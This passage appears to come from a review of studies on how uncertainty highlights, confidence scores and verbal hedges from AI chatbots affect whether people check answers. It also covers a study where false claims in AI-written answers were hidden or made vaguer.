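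Part of the support comes from the word highlights in the medical experiment. Models are often overconfident, and participants could raise the threshold above which a word was coloured, so much of a wrong answer may have stayed uncoloured. If people took uncoloured words to be correct, that would explain why they agreed with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues did not measure which words their participants believed, so this explanation is a guess.

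The step-by-step scores reduced checking. Link clicks fell from about 56 per 100 questions in the group that saw no marks to 32 in the group that saw the scores, and web searches fell from 34 to 25. This looks like relying on an alarm, and the researchers treat it as a risk. But part of the change was sensible, because people seem to have skipped searches mostly on questions the AI had got right. Those who saw the scores searched on 34 percent of the questions the AI got wrong, the same as the other group's overall average, and on only 16 percent of those it got right.

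One of Warren's interviewees said that if a chatbot was very confident, she would think, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Marks that point out good material could also discourage users from checking. *HoT* (2025), which describes a method for highlighting the facts that support an answer, warns that the highlights may fool users into accepting wrong answers.

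A pilot study shows why a baseline is necessary. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, had six people answer quiz questions with a chatbot that began some of its answers with "I'm not sure". The participants opened the source for 70 percent of those answers and 30 percent of the others. The warning may have raised checking from 30 percent, or its absence may have lowered checking from some higher level, or both. Without a group that never saw a warning, even a larger study could not separate compliance from reliance.

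### Removing doubtful claims

A developer can also use the alarm to change an answer before the reader sees it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers with the false parts highlighted, replaced with "[..]" or made vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became a move to another country in the 1950s. People trusted the model more when the false parts were hidden or made vaguer than when they were highlighted, and rated the answers about equally good.

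This checker made few errors because human annotators had decided which parts were false. An automatic checker would make more. If it highlights a true sentence by mistake, the reader can still read the sentence and disagree, but deleting the sentence would turn the false alarm into an omission.
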